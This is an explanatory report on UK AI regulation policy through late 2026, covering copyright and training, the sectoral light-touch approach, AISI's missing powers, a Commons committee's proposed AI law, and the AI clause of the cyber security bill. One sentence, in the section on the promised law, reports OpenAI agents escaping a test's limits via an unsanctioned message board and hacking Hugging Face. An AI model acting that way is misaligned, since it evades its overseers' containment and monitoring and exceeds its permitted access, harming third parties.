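In March 2026 the UK government chose to leave the question of imported models to the courts rather than change the law. One reason was that developers might respond to a change by delaying their models, restricting them or withdrawing them from the UK, which would also harm the many British start-ups that build on them.

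### The 2025 Act and the report it required

While the opt-out consultation was open, the Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament. Peers led by the film-maker Baroness Kidron repeatedly voted to make AI companies disclose the copyright works they used, and the government repeatedly had the Commons remove the amendments. The argument for disclosure was that owners cannot sue or ask for a fee if they do not know that a developer copied their work. Developers replied that listing every work would be costly and might expose trade secrets. A single web page can contain several works with different owners, and often no reliable record identifies them.

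The two Houses agreed to require ministers to publish a report. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026) describes this duty as part of a compromise. The Act passed on 19 June 2025 and gave ministers nine months to publish the report, according to *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026). Ministers also had to publish an economic impact assessment and, before either document, a progress statement, which DSIT published in December 2025 as *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*.

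In its report of 18 March 2026, the UK government dropped the opt-out as its preferred policy without choosing a replacement. It said that it needed more evidence and would not reform copyright until it was confident that the changes would work. On disclosure, it offered to develop best practice with industry, although more than 90% of respondents had said that developers should reveal their sources. Some respondents had suggested a compromise in which developers would publish a list of datasets and give details of individual works only to copyright owners checking for infringement. The government also replaced Vallance's labelling requirement with a plan to explore best practice.

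The report raised the possibility of a narrower exception for scientific research or uses in the public interest, such as finding harmful content online. The government could exclude models that generate competing works, so the exception might help a drug researcher but not the developer of a music generator. A narrower exception is more promising than the opt-out because it avoids much of the conflict with artists, but the government had not worked out its limits.

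The report only partly supports Vallance's argument about disadvantage. It accepts that permissive copyright law can attract training. But large developers also consider energy costs and computing power, already train mostly abroad and may see little reason to move. The argument is stronger for small British firms that fine-tune foreign models (train them further on specialist data), because they are less able to do this work overseas. Even these firms would gain little from an exception if the data they need is not publicly available. Three years after Vallance's warning, the government still described its evidence on how copyright affects UK AI as limited and uncertain.

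### Is it illegal to train a frontier model in the UK?

At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, went further than Vallance had, saying that it is "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in the UK because of copyright (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan was explaining why, in his view, the country had effectively banned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without a new law.

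John Buyers, an AI partner at CMS, replied that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. Training without permission can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a civil claim by the copyright owners. Buyers thought Narayan was referring to the difficulty and cost of licensing the enormous datasets such models need.

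That difficulty is real, but it is a poor substitute for a ban, because a company with enough money could buy the licences and train a model, however capable or dangerous, without breaching copyright. Under the ruling in Getty's case, a company can also train its model abroad on unlicensed work and offer it in the UK, as long as the model does not contain copies of that work.

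## Criticism of the light-touch approach and the government's replies

In his ninth recommendation, Vallance warned that regulating emerging technologies too early could stifle innovation, and advised the government to build expertise so that it could act "at the right time". But he did not say how to tell when that time had come, so a minister could claim to be following his advice whether they legislated within a year or never did.

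The resulting policy is usually called "light-touch", a label from outside government. Computer Weekly used it in its headline about the review, whereas DSIT called its framework "proportionate" and "pro-innovation". The 2022 paper set out most of the policy, but *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) traces it to 2018, when the government agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate".

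### Principles, powers and money

Roberts and colleagues saw good reasons to regulate by sector but doubted that regulators had the means to do it. The white paper gave regulators five principles to apply but no new enforcement powers, and guidance protects people only as well as the law behind it. For example, the College of Policing's guidance on live facial recognition sets out how forces can comply with data protection and human rights law, so a force that ignores it risks breaking the law. Regulators had also moved at different speeds. The ICO published a guide to auditing AI, while the equality regulator produced no AI guidance between 2018 and 2021.

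The government responded in February 2024, when DSIT announced £10 million to build regulators' AI skills, published guidance on applying the principles, and asked a number of regulators to set out their plans for AI by 30 April. Split equally among the more than ten regulators working on digital technology, the money would have come to less than £1 million each, less than the DRCF spent on its year-long advice pilot. That could pay for training and a few specialists, but it did not address the complaint about powers. In 2024, a House of Lords committee called for faster funding for the central support teams, powers for some regulators to investigate and impose sanctions, and a legal review of liability, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

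The complaint was still current in September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law as "patchy and confused". The committee of MPs and peers had heard of systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, so some victims will have no redress. DSIT had set up its central function to provide that coordination, and the finding suggests that officials with no authority over regulators could not do so.

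The committee also objected that AI developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, although these organisations are often smaller and less able to spot a fault. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wanted an oversight body "with teeth" and a law covering the whole supply chain.

Support for regulating by sector extended beyond ministers. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the MPs' final report before the 2024 election, called the sectoral approach right. At a UK Parliament hearing, Lord Kamall said that techUK was happy with it, while the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it more challenging. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the Conservative peer Mark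 Harper opposed a single AI regulator and argued that existing regulators should adopt a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Devolution is a further obstacle to a single AI law. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health and education systems, which are among the main places where people will encounter AI. Roberts and colleagues concluded that an Act covering every sector would have to rest on powers reserved to Westminster, such as powers over data protection, or get consent from the devolved governments. Otherwise it would breach the Sewel Convention, under which Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without consent.

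These are good arguments against replacing the existing regulators, but weaker ones against giving them more powers. A medicines regulator with the power to demand test results from an AI supplier would still know more about medicines than a new AI regulator would.

### General-purpose models

A single general-purpose AI model can answer shoppers' questions, summarise a patient's records and help a criminal write malicious software. Each regulator oversees uses in its own field, but none is responsible for what the model can do before anyone uses it. If the model has a dangerous flaw, every business that builds on it may inherit the flaw, and only the developer can fix it at the source. Roberts and colleagues thought the weaknesses of the UK's approach were particularly serious for these models.

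In its February 2024 response, DSIT largely accepted this criticism. It agreed that highly capable general-purpose systems challenge a context-based framework, and made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop them. Regulators would still make the rules for particular uses, but placing requirements on developers departed from the white paper's focus on uses.

Ministers did not follow it with a law. When an MP asked in April 2026 about compulsory safety assessments for AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan replied that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament). He said the role of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, was to build evidence to inform decisions. The MP's question, however, was about the small minority of systems for which regulation at the point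 of use may come too late.

### Who advised waiting

Vallance's case for restraint rested largely on what firms had told him. In February 2024, Michelle Donelan similarly defended the white paper by citing support from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as from start-ups, academics and civil society. The large developers' approval is poor evidence that the policy protects the public.

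The Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee, SCL reported. Its members feared that a few firms would come to control the market. They thought that policy had become too focused on a narrow idea of safety, and were not asking for more caution about AI. Large firms can also gain from strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, so industry's advice deserves the same scrutiny when it favours regulation as when it opposes it.

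By November 2026, some industry advice favoured intervention. Burnham told MPs that people in the leading AI companies had said it was needed because progress was accelerating without guardrails, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Ministers can therefore no longer cite industry's opinion as a reason to wait, as some did in 2023.

### Does flexibility pay?

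The best evidence for Vallance's warning comes from the European Union. Roberts and colleagues observed that its draft AI Act already did not deal well with large language models in 2023, and lawmakers had to revise it before it passed. If Parliament had written detailed technical rules a few years earlier, it would probably have needed to rewrite them too. But this is an argument only against detailed rules. A power to inspect a model or demand a company's test results goes out of date much more slowly, because it does not depend on how the model works.

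There is less evidence that restraint brings economic benefits. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The figures fit the view that heavier regulation slows access, but the UK had delays without any AI law, and the difference of four percentage points is small unless it includes the most capable models. The figures also measure access to products rather than the investment and new companies Vallance had promised.

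Supporters of regulation also make an economic argument. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that businesses and the public will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Using OECD estimates, the committee said AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. These estimates do not show how much of the gain depends on trust or how far a law would increase it.

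### A law promised and dropped

In late 2023, MPs asked Donelan whether to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament, and she said no, according to a UK Parliament transcript. By February 2024, DSIT accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, but it planned to legislate only once understanding of the risks had matured and ministers were confident that legislating was right. This was closer to a test for when to legislate than anything in Vallance's review, though ministers would decide for themselves when they had met it. The condition may also be impossible to meet if new models keep creating new risks before anyone fully understands the old ones.

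Labour promised to move sooner. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary in 2024, had said the party would turn the voluntary codes for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) into law and make the companies release their safety data (PoliticsHome, *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*). In March 2025 another minister, Feryal Clark, told an MP that the government still intended to legislate and would consult the public "in due course" (Parallel Parliament). But by June 2026 there was still no law. In the debate where Harper spoke, Lord Holmes of Richmond complained of a "wait-and-see, voluntary" approach (Westminster Brief).

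Waiting became harder to defend in July, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Narayan did not rule a law in or out. In a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

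The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had suggested a middle course between acting at once and waiting indefinitely. It said that frontier AI might eventually need its own regulator, and that a first bill could give ministers interim powers while a later one created the regulator. It also recommended that the government publish a timetable for any later bill, which would have set a date for Vallance's "right time".

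### The Commons committee and AISI's missing powers

The government did follow the other half of Vallance's recommendation, about expertise. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, and even critics of government policy praise it. But it is not a regulator, and it depends on developers to let it test their models.

Some developers had already refused to provide models by 2024. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the institute could not get some models for testing before release, although companies had agreed to provide them at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The Trump administration also asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, but had reversed that request by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph.

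These limits were central to *Guardrails for growth*, which MPs from three parties published on 18 November 2026. Voluntary cooperation, they argued, does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI considers a model less safe than its developer does. The committee found ten gaps in UK law and proposed five measures that would work together:

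- specific laws against known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a set of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are violated;
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm;
- an international convention on AI safety.

The duty to prevent harm is the most direct answer to the fear that law will go out of date. It sets the result Parliament wants and lets developers decide how to achieve it, so it need not mention any particular technology. But the duty is vague, because developers would need to know how much risk is acceptable. The lack of such a definition is the first gap on the committee's list.

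### The ministers' replies

On 12 October 2026, a month before the committee published its findings, Narayan told Parliament that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to manage the risks of AI. In the same statement, Narayan promised stronger government cyber defences and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

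In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but emphasised the need for expert institutions. His example was the factory inspectorate, created in 1833 with four inspectors because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The example supports his critics at least as well, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, whereas AISI needs a company's permission to examine a model.

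Burnham focused on international action. On 30 November, he told the Liaison Committee, made up of MPs who chair other committees, that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles that Burnham wants governments to adopt in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but it contains no plan for a British AI law.

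An international agreement is worth seeking because the most advanced models come mostly from the United States and China. A British law can also do little to recall a model's weights once a developer has released them for anyone to download. But an agreement would probably still need national laws to make it binding on companies, so Britain could prepare its own legislation while negotiating.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further on 6 December and rejected a national law. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he argued Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such a law, and that no country could pass one alone. He also thought that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive. Officials feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models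 if the government set up a new regulator. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds identified a real risk that developers would release their newest models later in Britain. The country needs those models to find weaknesses in its own computer systems before attackers do, and developers could more easily leave it until last because its market is smaller than the EU's. But he did not estimate how likely they would be to do so, and the EU's delay figures suggest that most releases would still arrive on time. His argument also makes AISI look weaker than ministers usually admit, because if it might lose access to models when Parliament gives it powers, the companies are setting the conditions for its testing.

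The table compares the committee's ten gaps with the closest position that ministers had taken by early December 2026.

| Gap in UK law | Ministers' closest position |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | AISI to publish details of new international standards for discussion |
| No legal power to obtain models | Voluntary access through AISI |
| No independent check on safety claims | A principle that outside experts should be able to check, perhaps from inside the companies |
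| Weak controls on training and on models used inside companies | A principle that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in |
| No duty to provide safety evidence before release | Opposition to a legal duty of independent testing |
| No compulsory reporting of AI incidents | A principle of rapid reporting; a legal duty to report serious cyber attacks on essential services |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Possible sanctions on some developers through the cyber security bill |
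| Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | A principle that models should be kept from bad actors |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Not among Burnham's four principles |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Not among Burnham's four principles |

Burnham therefore agreed with the committee about much of what AI companies should do, as Byrne pointed out at the hearing, but they differed on whether British law should require it. Byrne also illustrated the problem with relying on goodwill by noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

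### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

Ministers did seek one set of legal powers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly aims to protect essential services such as health, energy and water, but it also covers data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours and increases fines. On 19 October 2026, the government proposed an amendment on AI.

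Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a measure to help the government understand how cyber security incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to secondary legislation after consultation with industry. Smith, who opposed the amendment, thought it went much further and would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and impose sanctions on those that refused.

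Smith explained that if an energy company relies on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come within the bill's scope. This would give ministers some power over general-purpose models without a separate AI law. But the power would apply only through the services the bill protects, and would not help a job applicant rejected by biased software. Smith also objected that the government had added the clause so late that Parliament would have little more than a day to examine it. The objection is fair, because ministers would mostly set the limits of the power afterwards.

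The bill was not yet law on 30 November, when Burnham promised to pass it. If Smith is right about the clause, the government was seeking a power to require tests only weeks before Reynolds argued against a legal duty to test. The two positions are compatible, since ministers could require tests of a few critical suppliers without imposing a duty on every frontier developer. But American companies might object to either, and Reynolds did not explain why Britain would lose access to their models under a testing duty but not under the government's own clause.
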